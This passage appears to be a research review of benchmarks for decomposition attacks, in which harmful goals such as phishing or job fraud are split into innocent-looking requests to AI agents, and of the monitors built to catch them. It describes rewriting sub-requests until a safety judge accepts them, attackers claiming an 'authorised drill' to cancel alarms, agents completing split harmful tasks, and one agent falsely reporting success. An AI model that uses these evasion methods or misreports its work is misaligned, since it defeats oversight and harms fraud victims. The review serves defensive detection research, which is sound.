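*FragBench* has 24 campaigns, each with a different goal, and 100 variations of each campaign that change details such as file names and addresses. A high score on all 2,400 attacks would be weak evidence that a detector can catch attacks with other goals.

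### Goals from existing harm benchmarks

The third approach is to reuse an existing list of harmful goals. The agent portion of DecomposedHarm, the dataset from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, adapts tasks from AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents. People checked the split versions. Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 benign decompositions from DecomposedHarm. The harmful set is about 12 times the size of BSD's set of biology questions.

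The goals are also more like projects. In one, the agent writes a phishing email to collect passwords, logs in with them, and sends the stolen data to the attacker. This resembles the reported incidents much more than a multiple-choice question does.

These goals may be too easy. Brown and colleagues list AgentHarm among the benchmarks whose straightforward tasks don't challenge current open models. DecomposedHarm's split attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, but that figure is only $r_{\text{attack}}$, and the uplift would be zero if a small unguarded model also succeeded 87% of the time.

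Pramod and colleagues used a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, to write the agent's side of every attack, which suggests that many of the goals are easy. The evidence is weak, though, because the same model also simulated the tools. In the phishing example, Gemma invented the stolen passwords, so the trace doesn't show that the email would have fooled anyone.

How much it matters that the goals are easy depends on how the score is used. Some real attackers pursue easy goals through commercial services, as the job scheme shows, so a test of how many attackers a detector catches should include easy goals. But they are a bad basis for estimating how much harm the detector prevents, because a banned attacker can finish an easy project on an open model.

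### How long a goal stays hard

The best open models could already answer BSD's questions. Two of the three models that set the answer key, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, have open weights, so anyone can download them. An attacker who could run or rent either one had little need to split these questions. The difficulty filter tested only Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B. GPT-5 gave Qwen3-235B no uplift, which is about what one would expect, although Gemini 2.5 Pro still added 12 points (give or take 6).

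The models that an attacker can download also keep improving. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag was six months if an open model counted as having caught up only when its estimated score was higher than the closed model's.

Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one number. Mixtral-8x22B scores 121 and GPT-5 scores 150. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scores 152, which matches GPT-5 within the margin of error. So about eight months after GPT-5 came out, an attacker could download a roughly equally capable model and would usually be wasting effort by splitting up a harmful task to get GPT-5's help.

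The lag differs by subject and by the attacker's hardware. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten. Neither figure covers biology, BSD's main subject. Attackers limited to a consumer graphics card wait longer, up to about a year according to a finding Epoch published in August 2025.

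Epoch warns that its four-month figure may understate the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs hold back some of their best models. The second reason hardly matters here, since attackers can't use unreleased models.

A builder can rerun the difficulty filter with a current open model, but fewer candidates would probably pass because the gap between closed and open models is smaller. GPT-4.1 scores about 16 points above Mixtral-8x22B on Epoch's index, and with that gap around 1% of BSD's candidates passed. In early 2026, the best closed models scored an average of 8 points above the best open ones.

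Refusals also change, in both directions. The two Claude models used as BSD's filter refused these questions, but when asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% of them correctly and o3-mini answered 77.7%. Most of the set therefore failed the second condition for an attacker with access to o3-mini. GPT-5 later refused nearly all of the questions.

Brown and colleagues anticipate some of this. They argue that a commercial service can provide uplift even to an attacker who has an equally good model, for instance because the attacker's own computer runs it a hundred times more slowly. They also suggest that a weak model can stand in for a person without expertise. The first argument is plausible, but BSD doesn't measure speed. The second is weaker than it seems, because a person without expertise can also download the latest open model.

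A practical remedy is to record, for each goal, which weak model failed, how often, which guarded model refused, and the date of each result. Testing 50 questions five times each takes 250 calls per weak model, few enough to repeat the difficulty test whenever a better open model appears. Goals that have become easy can then stay in the dataset as examples of low-uplift misuse.

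## Splitting a goal and checking that the parts still achieve it

A valid split of a harmful goal has to meet two conditions. Each sub-request must pass a judge that sees it alone, and the sub-requests together must achieve the goal. For a goal $h$ and sub-requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$,

$$J(q_i) = \text{allow for every } i \quad \text{and} \quad E(q_1, \dots, q_k) \models h,$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict on one sub-request and $E$ is the result when a model carries out all of them. *FragBench* uses essentially this rule. It is stricter than the definition in Pramod and colleagues' work, because a sub-request can fail a judge without achieving the goal by itself.

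The two conditions conflict because an easy way to get a request past a judge is to make it vaguer, and a vague request may not achieve anything. For example, a model might refuse to write interview answers for an applicant who has plainly invented his career. It would explain what makes a good interview answer, but that advice wouldn't get him the job. *FragBench* describes the same problem with AI agents. If a request is softened too much, the model no longer treats it as a request to do something, so it replies with text instead of using a tool.

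In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) started from the parts instead of the goal and ran into the same conflict. They assembled harmful tasks from actions that are neutral in the abstract, such as adding rows to a database. Some of these actions became harmful instructions once they filled in the particulars, because the details that make a request useful to an attacker often also reveal the harm. For example, a safety filter readily refuses a request to add a backdated row to an audit log.

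### How FragBench builds an attack

The builders of *FragBench* turn their 24 hand-written seed prompts into split attacks as follows.

1. They replace file names, web addresses and similar particulars in each seed with variables.
2. Claude Opus splits the seed into 4 to 16 sub-requests. This split then stays the same for the whole campaign.
3. Different values for the variables give the 100 variants of each campaign.
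4. The sub-requests run in separate sessions with no shared memory, so one part usually saves its result to a file that the next part reads.
5. Each sub-request gets ten wordings. Most of the experiments use six of them, because the other four performed poorly.
6. The second author who compares the seeds with the incident reports also checks that each split is sensible and that the parts connect.

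The file names in step 4 keep the attack working across sessions. Because they recur, a detector can also use them to link those sessions.

In the next stage, a language model judges each sub-request and labels it "allow", "refuse" or "ambiguous". If the label isn't "allow", a second model reads the judge's explanation and writes up to three new versions per round, for up to ten rounds. The reward is 1 for "allow", 0.3 for "ambiguous" and −1 for "refuse". The builders call this reinforcement learning, although it changes only the prompts, by keeping successful rewrites and showing them to the rewriting model as examples.

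The reward depends only on the judge, so nothing at this stage stops the rewriter from making a request useless. A separate stage tests for this by giving an "actor" model the accepted sub-requests and 24 sets of tools. The tools run in isolated containers with mock targets, so the actor can't reach any real system. A "checker" model then reads the original goal, the sub-requests in order and the log of the actor's actions. It decides whether every part served its purpose and whether the results together achieve the goal.

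If the checker rejects an attack, a person reads the log, fixes the seed by hand and sends it through both stages again. The builders sort the faults into four types: the log is missing, the log is unreadable, the agent called no tools, or it called tools and got no results. All four are technical, and none covers an agent that used its tools properly but did the wrong thing, although the builders say they reject those attacks too. The results section doesn't report how many attacks failed in the sandbox, so it's unclear how often the two conditions conflicted.

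The finished set has 2,400 attacks with 25,400 sub-requests, or between 10 and 11 per attack. Running all of them produced 93,280 tool calls. The whole project cost only about 5,000 US dollars in API and cloud fees, or roughly 2 dollars per attack. But the 100 variants of each campaign share one split and differ only in details and wording, so only about 254 sub-requests differ in substance. Training a detector on one variant of each campaign therefore covers nearly all of them.

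### Human review and ratings of the combined answer

Human reviewers, like those who checked the splits in DecomposedHarm, can catch a split that makes no sense, but they have to imagine how a model would respond to each request. Pramod and colleagues built 582 traces labelled as harmful from that dataset, and could mark where the agent first commits to something harmful in 548 of them. In the other 34, about 6%, a rater found no concretely harmful action. Anyone who builds traces from somebody else's splits therefore has to check the splits again, or some of the traces labelled as attacks will contain no harm.

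Human review would also be expensive for a dataset as large as *TwinGate*'s, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built to train and test a detector. It has over 3.6 million requests and 8,681 harmful goals, with the goals taken from four existing safety benchmarks. Three models with their refusals removed split the goals into questions. An automated check then judges whether the target model treats each question as safe, and rates the answer formed by combining the replies. Sun and colleagues keep a split only if the combined answer gets the highest rating, which means it is both harmful and actionable.

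A rating of this kind can't show where the harmful content came from. In the paper's example, the goal is to burn down a house for the insurance money, and the three questions are about how electrical faults cause fires. The combined answer contains instructions for arson. General facts about wiring are in any library, so the model that wrote the combined answer may have supplied the harmful part from its own knowledge. If it did, the attacker didn't need the three questions.

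A simple control that would catch this is to ask the combining model for the answer without showing it any of the replies, and drop the split if the rating is just as high. The paper's account of how the dataset was built doesn't mention such a control. Glukhov and colleagues' measure of leaked information similarly subtracts what the attacker already knew. Answers that sound actionable also get higher ratings, and a model can't always tell whether instructions would work.

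### Inspecting what the agent changed

Kothamasu and colleagues check the state of the computer systems after the attack. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, chat and file storage. They wrote 101 task templates by hand, each a graph of steps in which later steps need the results of earlier ones. Software filled the templates with suitable actions from a catalogue of 335, and Claude Haiku 4.5 removed implausible combinations. GPT-4o wrote the task descriptions, which the researchers reviewed.

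GPT-4o also split each task into 3 to 9 sub-requests. The agent receives each one in a fresh session, and only the changes it has made to files and records carry over. At the end, about four checks per task test whether the attack had its intended effects, for example whether a certain row is now in the database. Three quarters of the checks follow fixed rules. GPT-4o judges the rest, such as whether a forged document is plausible, and it agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time in a sample of 150.

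The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks. A full success means every check passed. In the split condition, a task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its parts.

| Agent | Refused, asked directly | Refused, split | Full success, asked directly | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
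| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Whether a split achieves its goal depends on the agent that carries it out. The same 253 splits gave about 172 full successes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 108 with the much more capable Claude Opus 5. Opus refused more often, but that explains only part of the gap. Kothamasu and colleagues read some of the runs and blame "overthinking", which is plausible but hard to verify.

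DecompBench measures whether split tasks succeed but doesn't use the results to select tasks. If a builder reused all 253 splits and labelled each one a completed attack, nearly a third of the labels would be wrong even with the most successful agent. Depending on the agent, refusals account for 3% to 32% of failed split tasks, and ordinary mistakes account for the rest. In 198 failures by GPT-5-mini, 57% of the first errors came in the last third of the sub-requests, so a failed attack can look exactly like a successful one for most of its length.

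Inspecting the systems also catches failures that the agent doesn't notice. In one run, the agent had to get information from each of three employees in turn. It misread one reply, used the wrong value from then on, and reported success at every step, although none of the required changes had happened. A checker that relied on the agent's own messages would probably have counted this as a working attack.

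The method can miss harm that nobody thought to write a check for. It can also be too strict, because it counts an attack as a failure if the attacker steals the data but forgets to clean up afterwards. Claude Opus 5 fully completed 42.7% of the split tasks but passed 61.9% of all the individual checks, which means many of the attempts counted as failures still did part of the damage.

Like BSD, DecompBench requires that a weak model without safeguards can't do the task. Kothamasu and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that no longer refuses, and it completed none of the 253 tasks. This is a weak test, since Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download, completed 15.7% of the tasks without any splitting.

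### Checking one phase at a time

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with an automated attacker called STING. A planning model divides a harmful task from AgentHarm into phases, and an attacking model works through them in one conversation with the agent. After each reply, one judge looks for a refusal and another decides whether the current phase is complete. The attacker then tries again in different words or moves on to the next phase. It gets ten turns per plan and up to ten plans, and an attack succeeds when the agent completes every phase of one plan.

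People who checked a sample of 260 verdicts mostly agreed with the phase judge, which had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94. But the judge only assesses whether each phase is complete. If the plan leaves out something the goal requires, every phase can pass even though the attack doesn't achieve the goal.

AgentHarm also has hand-written rules that score whether the agent used the right tools, in the right order and with suitable inputs. The rule scores usually agree with the judge's (their correlation is 0.96), but some runs score well on only one of the two. Some models completed a phase from what they already knew, without using any tool, so they scored well with the judge but poorly on the rules. In other runs, mostly in languages other than English, the agent used the tools well enough to score highly on the rules, but their output didn't serve the purpose.

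The measures can move in opposite directions. When the prompts named the tools to use, GPT-5.1's rule-based score rose from 31.4 to 36.7, while the share of tasks with a fully completed plan fell from 49.8% to 38.6%. The margins of error are about 8 and 10 points, so this could be partly noise. A builder who kept only traces that pass both checks would lose some real attacks but would have fewer traces in which nothing harmful happened.

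### When a judge selects the attacks

In *FragBench*, a rewriter changes each sub-request until a single-request judge accepts it. The paper correctly says that this judge is near chance on the finished dataset "by construction", so the judge's score is almost no evidence of how hard decomposed attacks are to detect. The paper doesn't list the judge among the detectors it scores.

Suppose detectors A and B each flag 40 of 100 harmful sub-requests, and 20 of these are the same. If a builder keeps only the 60 that A misses, A's recall on them is zero, while B flags 20 and has a recall of 33%. This difference is misleading, because both detectors have a recall of 40% on the full set, and selecting with B instead would reverse the scores.

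Rewriting makes the effect stronger than selection alone would. With three new versions per round and ten rounds, a sub-request gets up to 30 further attempts. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of harmful wordings at random, it would accept at least one of 30 harmful versions 79% of the time. An accepted sub-request may therefore be harmless on its face, or the search may just have found a harmful wording that the judge wrongly accepts.

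The pass rates in *FragBench* also show that judges disagree in both directions. The table gives the percentage of sub-requests that each judge accepted before any rewriting, for two of the 24 campaigns (the job scheme and the PROMPTSTEAL malware). The figure is a rough average where the paper has several runs with the same judge.

| Sub-requests | Llama Guard 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
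|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheme, plain wording | 98 | 67 | 61 |
| PROMPTSTEAL, one of the disguised wordings | 19 | 77 | 74 |

Llama Guard 4 is a small safety classifier that the builders consider the weakest of the three judges. It was the weakest on the job scheme but by far the strictest on the disguised PROMPTSTEAL requests. So a dataset that gets past a strong judge may still be easy for a weaker one to catch.

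After rewriting, the acceptance rate was at least 90% for every combination of campaign, wording and judge. Opus 4.6, for example, went from accepting about 71% of sub-requests on average to 97% when another instance of Opus did the rewriting. But each rate was measured with the same judge whose verdicts guided the rewriter. Somebody testing a new detector would also want to know whether Opus would accept a sub-request tuned against Sonnet, which these rates don't show.

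Kothamasu and colleagues avoid most of this problem. They gave all 1,522 of their sub-requests, one at a time, to three guard models that had played no part in building the dataset, and the guards classified 96.5% to 97.3% of them as harmless. They report this result as a measurement and don't use it to filter the data. The guards could therefore have done well, which makes their low flag rate informative.

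It is weaker evidence that the sub-requests are innocent. One of the three guards was Llama Guard 4, which also accepted 98% of the plainly worded job-scheme requests, while Opus 4.6 accepted only 61%. The guards agreed with a human annotator on 95% to 99% of a sample of 150 sub-requests, but almost all of these were presumably harmless, so a guard that never flagged anything would have scored nearly as well. The agents' own refusals are better evidence, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused at least one part of 16.6% of the tasks.

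A builder who needs to select can at least use a judge from a different model family than the detectors under test, and publish the original sub-requests as well as any rewritten ones. *FragBench* publishes its variants from before rewriting and lets vetted researchers request the rewritten ones. Results on the two versions aren't comparable. Opus 4.6 objected to about 39% of the plainly worded job-scheme requests, and all the variants share the same parts, so nearly all of those attacks probably contain something a stateless detector could flag.

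### A fixed split and an attacker who improvises

*FragBench* acknowledges that a real attacker would probably split the work along the way, into pieces of varying size. It uses a fixed split because that was easier to verify and test. This is a fair reason, since the second author had 24 splits to review instead of 2,400, and a person repairing a failed run knows which seed to fix. The drawback is that each campaign contains one plan, repeated 100 times. Sun and colleagues have up to three splits for each goal, from different splitting models, which gives a detector less chance to memorise a particular plan.

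The released attacks also leave out failed attempts, because the rewriter discards drafts that the judge refused and the manual repairs remove runs that went wrong. They resemble the log of an attacker who rehearsed on another model and sent only the final version to the real service. Some attackers may do that, but it works only if the rehearsal model refuses the same requests as the real service. An attacker who experiments on the service itself leaves refused drafts in the log, and these would be some of the best evidence for a stateful detector. The logs that Cisco Talos recovered contain many failed attempts.

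STING gives some idea of how much a tidy trace leaves out. Talokar and colleagues count the plans the attacker has to try. If $S$ is the number of the first plan that works, the discovery curve is

$$D(s) = \Pr(S \le s),$$

the share of harmful tasks that the attacker has completed after at most $s$ plans. A task that falls to the fourth plan comes with three failed conversations, each up to ten turns long. A dataset that kept only the fourth would lose most of the attacker's activity.

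The paper condenses the curve into one number by adding up $D(1)$ to $D(10)$, where a higher total means earlier success. The full curve is more useful to a dataset builder because different curves can have the same total. The total is 5 if half of the tasks succeed on the first plan and the rest never succeed, but it is also 5 if every task succeeds on the sixth plan. The successful attackers' logs would contain no failures in the first case and five each in the second.

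With a single direct prompt, the open model Qwen3-Next had a rule-based score of 35.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 16.0. STING raised these scores to 72.7 and 32.3 using up to ten plans. Part of the increase comes from having more attempts, because Talokar and colleagues take the best score across all the plans, while the direct prompt gets only one try. Five plans produced most of the increase, with scores of 67.8 and 28.0.

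The initial plan seems to matter more than skill at improvising. When Talokar and colleagues replaced the attacking model and both judges with a smaller model, the average score changed by less than 3 points. When they also weakened the planning model, the score fell from 69.7 to 58.8, and the phases it planned overlapped more in the tools they needed. This gives some support for putting effort into a good fixed split, but the smaller attacker could still retry, so the experiment doesn't show how well a plan works without retries.

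Simply cutting STING's conversations into separate sessions would not produce a cross-session dataset with an attacker that improvises. STING's follow-up messages rely on what the agent has already said, and many would make no sense to an agent without that history. The splitting program that Sun and colleagues use adapts its questions as it goes, and the questions don't depend on a shared conversation, but their dataset keeps only the splits that succeeded.

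Keeping the failures needn't take much extra work, because these pipelines already generate them. *FragBench*'s sandbox records every model call, and its rewriter produces thousands of refused drafts. A builder could put some of those drafts and failed runs back into the attacker's trace, before the versions that worked. The drafts would be realistic only to the extent that the judge refuses what the real service would refuse.

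## Labelling harm that no single request contains

An attacker's history can contain sub-requests that worked, drafts that were refused and unrelated questions, and the dataset builder has to decide which of these count as harmful. The label can apply to a request, a session, an account or a campaign (everything one group does towards one goal). This choice changes a detector's score even when its alarms stay the same.

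### One set of alarms, four scores

Suppose two contractors in the job-application scheme each have one account. Together they send 40 requests for application material in 14 sessions, and they also use the accounts for other things. A detector raises two alarms, both on the first contractor's account. One is for a request for a cover letter, and the other is for a question about a holiday.

| The label attaches to | Harmful units | Caught | Recall | False alarms |
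|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Session | 14 | 1 | 7% | 1 |
| Account | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Campaign | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Request labels suit a service that responds to alarms by blocking individual replies, and account labels suit one that bans users. Campaign labels make sense only if somebody follows up each alarm by looking for related accounts, because otherwise the second contractor can carry on. With account or campaign labels, the alarm about the holiday no longer counts as a mistake, even though the holiday had nothing to do with the scheme.

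### Labels from the original goal

BSD, the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, gives each sub-request the label of the question it came from. It labels sub-requests harmful if models refused the original question and harmless if they answered it. This takes little work and is consistent because nobody has to judge thousands of innocent-looking requests.

This rule labels a request by the goal it came from, not by its content. A request for a cover letter would be labelled harmful if it came from the goal "get hired under a false identity" and harmless if it came from "apply for a job", even if the wording were the same. A sub-request that came from a harmful goal also gets the harmful label even if it contributes nothing to the answer. The rule works better for a user's whole set of sub-requests, as long as somebody has checked that together they achieve the goal.

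### Labels from a broken policy

CSTM-Bench, the benchmark in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, defines harm according to the AI agent's job. Each scenario gives the agent one of seven roles, such as customer support or financial advice, and a short policy on what it may and must not do. The paper calls the agent's role its "identity anchor". In one six-session attack, a user asks a software-maintenance agent what data sources exist, gets it to read and summarise a configuration file, and then has it send the summary to an outside address.

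With a written policy, labellers can settle many cases that would otherwise depend on their personal judgement. For example, running code breaks the customer-support policy no matter who asks for it, while deploying software is part of the maintenance agent's job.

The drawback is that one request often breaks the policy by itself. In tests from April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session separately and flagged at least one session in each of the 26 attacks. So the first version of CSTM-Bench contains little harm that shows up only across sessions.

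For the second version, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the flagged sessions to look like authorised work, keeping details such as file paths and web addresses. Sonnet then caught 14 of the 26 attacks when it read the sessions separately. When it read the whole log at once, it caught 13, down from 23.

The sessions kept their original labels after the rewording. Opus had to list the details it kept, and the dataset includes those lists, but the paper reports no results from checking whether the reworded sessions still break the policy. Some of the lost recall could therefore come from attacks that the rewording made harmless.

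CSTM-Bench also tries to label the moment when an attack achieves its aim, so that only earlier alarms count as in time. The paper variously gives the number of attack types with this label as 19, 16 and 6 out of 26. Without the label, an alarm at any point counts as in time. When Sonnet reads the whole log and gives a single verdict at the end, the scoring program marks every message of the attack as detected, including the early ones. In the published results, every detector catches the same share of attacks in time as it catches at all, so the timing label has no effect.

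### Labels from accumulated capabilities

Isak and Dressman label an attack by what the attacker has obtained by the end. A language model compares the combined output of all the sessions with a checklist for the goal, and the attack counts as a success if that output covers at least half of the items.

Partial credit makes sense for slow attacks, but a run that completes half the checklist hasn't necessarily produced a working attack. Five of the eight phishing items are about the fake login page, so a run that produced a page and no email can count as a success.

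The judge also seems to have awarded points for features of components that were missing. In runs with gpt-5.6-sol, it never found a login page, yet in 21.7% of them it awarded the point for a page without a "demo" label. The same happened with the email. These two unearned points could bring an attack with two real components to the threshold of four.

Their detector, Magnet (August 2026), keeps a similar checklist for each user. If the vector $v_j$ is the row of 1s and 0s that a model fills in from the assistant's output in session $j$, the user's record after $m$ sessions is

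$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_m,$$

where $\lor$ means that an entry is 1 if it is 1 in any of the sessions. Here is an invented record for the job scheme, with four capabilities.

| Session | Résumé | Invented reference | Interview answers | Cover story for a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: résumé for one name | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday: a recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday: résumé for another name | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
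| Tuesday: interview questions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The user now has two of the four capabilities, so a threshold of 50% would flag the account. The main attraction of the method is that the recipe doesn't dilute the record. But an honest applicant who wanted a résumé and interview practice would have the same record. Combining the vectors also discards the best evidence in this case, that the two résumés were for different people. An expert could add an entry for a second identity, but would have to think of it in advance.

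Entries also never expire. Suppose each capability has a 2% chance of turning up innocently in any one session. After 50 sessions, an honest user's record would have a 64% chance of containing any given capability and, if the capabilities turned up independently, about an 86% chance of containing at least two of the four. Performance held up fairly well when Isak and Dressman tested attackers who add innocent sessions, but they don't report a test on long histories of honest users, where this problem would appear.

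On 336 scenarios, Magnet had a recall of 75.0%, against 44.6% for a detector that judged each session alone. Precision was about 95% for both. The benign examples came from real ChatGPT conversations and, apparently, from failed attack attempts. Under this scheme, somebody who tried to build a phishing kit and got three of the eight items is labelled benign. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much harm the model enabled, but a service looking for attackers would want to flag this person.

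### The harm window

A label on a whole trace also gives a detector full credit for an alarm that comes after the damage. Pramod and colleagues address this in their October 2026 benchmark by marking three points in each harmful trace:

- The evidence onset, $E$, is the first message in which the agent commits to any harmful action.
- The goal onset, $O$, is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's final goal.
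- The execution onset, $O_{\text{exec}}$, is the first tool call at or after $O$ (or $O$ itself if no tool call follows).

The harm window is $W = [E, O_{\text{exec}}]$. A detector gets credit for a trace only if its first flag, $t^*$, is inside the window. Its final score is the share of harmful traces for which it gets credit.

In the paper's phishing trace, the agent drafts the email at message 14, and at message 25 it commits to sending it. It logs in with a stolen password at message 51. At message 67 it says it will send the stolen financial data to the attacker, and at message 68 it does. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68, which is unusually wide, since the median for decomposed attacks is 10 messages.

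DecomposedHarm, which supplied the seeds, uses a more generous rule. It credits any flag at or before the sub-request that makes the goal achievable, so a detector could flag the opening message of an attack and receive full credit. Pramod and colleagues count such a flag as too early. At that point in the phishing trace, the user has only asked for public information about a company, so there would be little reason to interrupt.

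The rule suits agents better than chatbots. The labelling instructions exclude unsent drafts, because a draft alone harms nobody. In the job scheme, the fraudster copies the cover letter out of the chat and sends it himself, so the trace would probably have no evidence onset.

### How one model completed the traces

DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side of each conversation, so Pramod and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B-A4B to generate the rest. After each user message, they gave Gemma the conversation so far, and it generated the agent's reply, any calls to a fixed list of 25 tools, and made-up results for those calls.

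They then made a second version of each harmful trace by inserting a benign request into each gap between sub-requests with a probability of one half. This raised the number of harmful traces from 582 to 1,164.

Gemma's instructions were to portray an agent that fails to notice the attack. The prompt also included the attacker's real goal, because many sub-requests are ambiguous without it. As a result, the agent sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked for it. This is one reason for having a separate evidence onset. Of the 1,059 traces where a rater found one, it came before the goal onset in 636, or 60%. (Having a single model write everything creates other risks, which the two ablations in the paper test only in part.)

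The goal onset comes from DecomposedHarm's own mark. In about 17% of the traces, that mark is late because it is on a repetition of the damaging action instead of the first occurrence.

### High recall, early flags

When any flag on a harmful trace counted as a detection, most monitors had a recall between 78% and 96%, with false alarms on at most 10% of benign traces. But for the monitors in the main results, the first flag was inside the harm window in only 14% to 50% of attacks. Across all ten monitors that could meet the false-alarm limit, the lowest share was 6%.

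The table gives percentages for five monitors, all using Gemma. The figures in the third column are optimistic because they use whichever threshold gave the best result on the test data. For the last column, Pramod and colleagues set the threshold beforehand on a separate tenth of the benign traces.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Recall | First flag in window | In window, threshold set beforehand |
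|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78 | 33 | 33 |
| Whole conversation, for overall intent | 96 | 17 | 4 |
| Whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94 | 43 | 21 |
| Suspicious quotes picked out by another model call | 93 | 50 | 38 |
| User messages and tool results, for a harmful goal | 94 | 14 | 3 |

Nearly all the flags outside the window were early. With the threshold set beforehand, no monitor flagged more than 3% of harmful traces late.

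Many of these early flags look reasonable. The monitor that judges overall intent often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it, which is arguably the best time to step in. These flags got no credit because the window always opens on one of the agent's messages. When Pramod and colleagues moved them to the agent's next message, the monitor's score rose from 17% to 41%.

Of the 21 flags examined that came more than one message early, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email, which the labelling rules deliberately exclude. Two were on actions that were already harmful, so the labels were late, and one had no justification. The low scores therefore mostly reflect a disagreement over whether preparation counts as harm, and they aren't good evidence that the monitors flag at random.

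Preparation is still a weak reason to block someone, because a company's security staff might draft a fake phishing email to train their colleagues. The benign traces test part of this problem, since they often start with the same research step as the matching attack.

### Traces that end in a refusal

Pramod and colleagues made what they call refusal twins to get traces with the same beginning but a different outcome. They copied each of 548 harmful traces up to a certain point and added a message in which the agent refuses to go on. Each trace has three twins, one with the refusal at the evidence onset, one at the goal onset and one at a random step between them, for a total of 1,644 twins.

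If the agent refuses at the evidence onset, it has done nothing harmful according to the labels, so any flag is a false alarm. Monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these twins on most models. The monitor that judges overall intent flagged 82% to 99% on the nine models that could meet the 10% limit. It also gave the refusal message itself an average suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on all but the smallest model, apparently because it treated a refusal that mentions fraud as confirmation of fraud.

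Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the label applies to. The agent in the twin behaved well, but the user is the same attacker sending the same requests, and may try again. If the labels applied to accounts, every one of these flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that there are grounds for suspicion. The twins are a good test of whether a monitor responds to what the agent did, but 28% to 48% shouldn't be read as the false-positive rate for honest users.

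### How much the raters agree

Claude Opus 5 chose the evidence onsets without seeing the attacker's goal or the existing label. GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled 40 of the traces again under the same instructions. The two models chose exactly the same message in 27 of the 40, or 67.5%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Most of their disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. A second run of Claude agreed with the first on 37 traces, but this only shows that Claude is consistent, and no human labelled any of the traces.

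Changing the labelling procedure made an even bigger difference. In an earlier round, 548 of the 582 original traces were labelled with an evidence onset. When Claude relabelled all 582 blind, the onset stayed at the same message in only 212 of those 548, moved in 294, usually to a later message, and disappeared in 42. The number of original traces with no harmful action rose from 34 to 70, or 12% of the attacks.

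The median window is 10 messages, so moving the onset by three messages can easily change whether a flag counts as early or correct. This makes small differences between monitors on this score hard to interpret. The refusal twins still use the labels from the earlier round.

### The tester and the intruder

An authorised security tester and an intruder can both ask an agent to scan a server, look for weak passwords and write up the findings. Their requests can be identical, and the only difference is that the server's owner hired the tester.

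Let $x$ be the complete text of a user's history, including the replies and tool calls, and let $\pi$ be the share of intruders among the people who do this kind of work. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{intruder} \mid x) = \frac{\pi \, P(x \mid \text{intruder})}{\pi \, P(x \mid \text{intruder}) + (1-\pi)\, P(x \mid \text{tester})}.$$

If both groups are equally likely to produce $x$, this reduces to $\pi$, and the text doesn't help tell them apart. With one intruder for every nine testers, a detector can flag all ten people and be wrong about nine, or flag nobody and miss the intruder. A stateful detector does no better, because $x$ already includes the whole history.

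Real testers and intruders probably differ in what they write. A tester usually has to write a report for the client and stay within an agreed list of targets. But an intruder can easily copy these habits, and the drop in recall on the reworded sessions in CSTM-Bench suggests that current models often misclassify this imitation as real testing. Cisco Talos couldn't determine whether one apparent tester was genuine, even with 64 sessions of logs.

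A label can still be meaningful if it records a fact that isn't in the text, such as whether a server's owner gave permission. The dataset builder can decide this for each constructed trace. The builder could also add a field that a real service might be able to check, such as proof that the user controls the server. Testing a detector with and without this field would show how much verification helps the detector.

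A typed claim of permission is much weaker evidence, since anybody can make one. In some CSTM-Bench attacks, the attacker uses a final session to claim that the earlier ones were an authorised drill and to ask the detector to withdraw its alarm. A detector that complies has missed the attack. This rule is sensible when the builder knows the claim is false, but it doesn't cover an honest tester who writes the same sentence.

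The label could also depend on where the agent is deployed. If a customer-support agent's policy forbids it to run code, the tester and the intruder both break the policy by asking for a scan, so their traces get the same label. This removes the contradiction, but the label no longer shows which of them is the criminal.

Magnet's approach also gives them the same label, because they have obtained the same capabilities. This is defensible if an alarm leads to a closer look at the account rather than a ban. Isak and Dressman argue for keeping intent and capability as separate signals, so that a service can decide how to combine them.

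A label can also be a probability. If there is one intruder for every nine testers, the builder would label all ten traces 0.1, and a detector that scored each one 0.1 would be exactly right. Setting this label requires an estimate of the share of intruders among people who behave like testers, which none of these papers provides.

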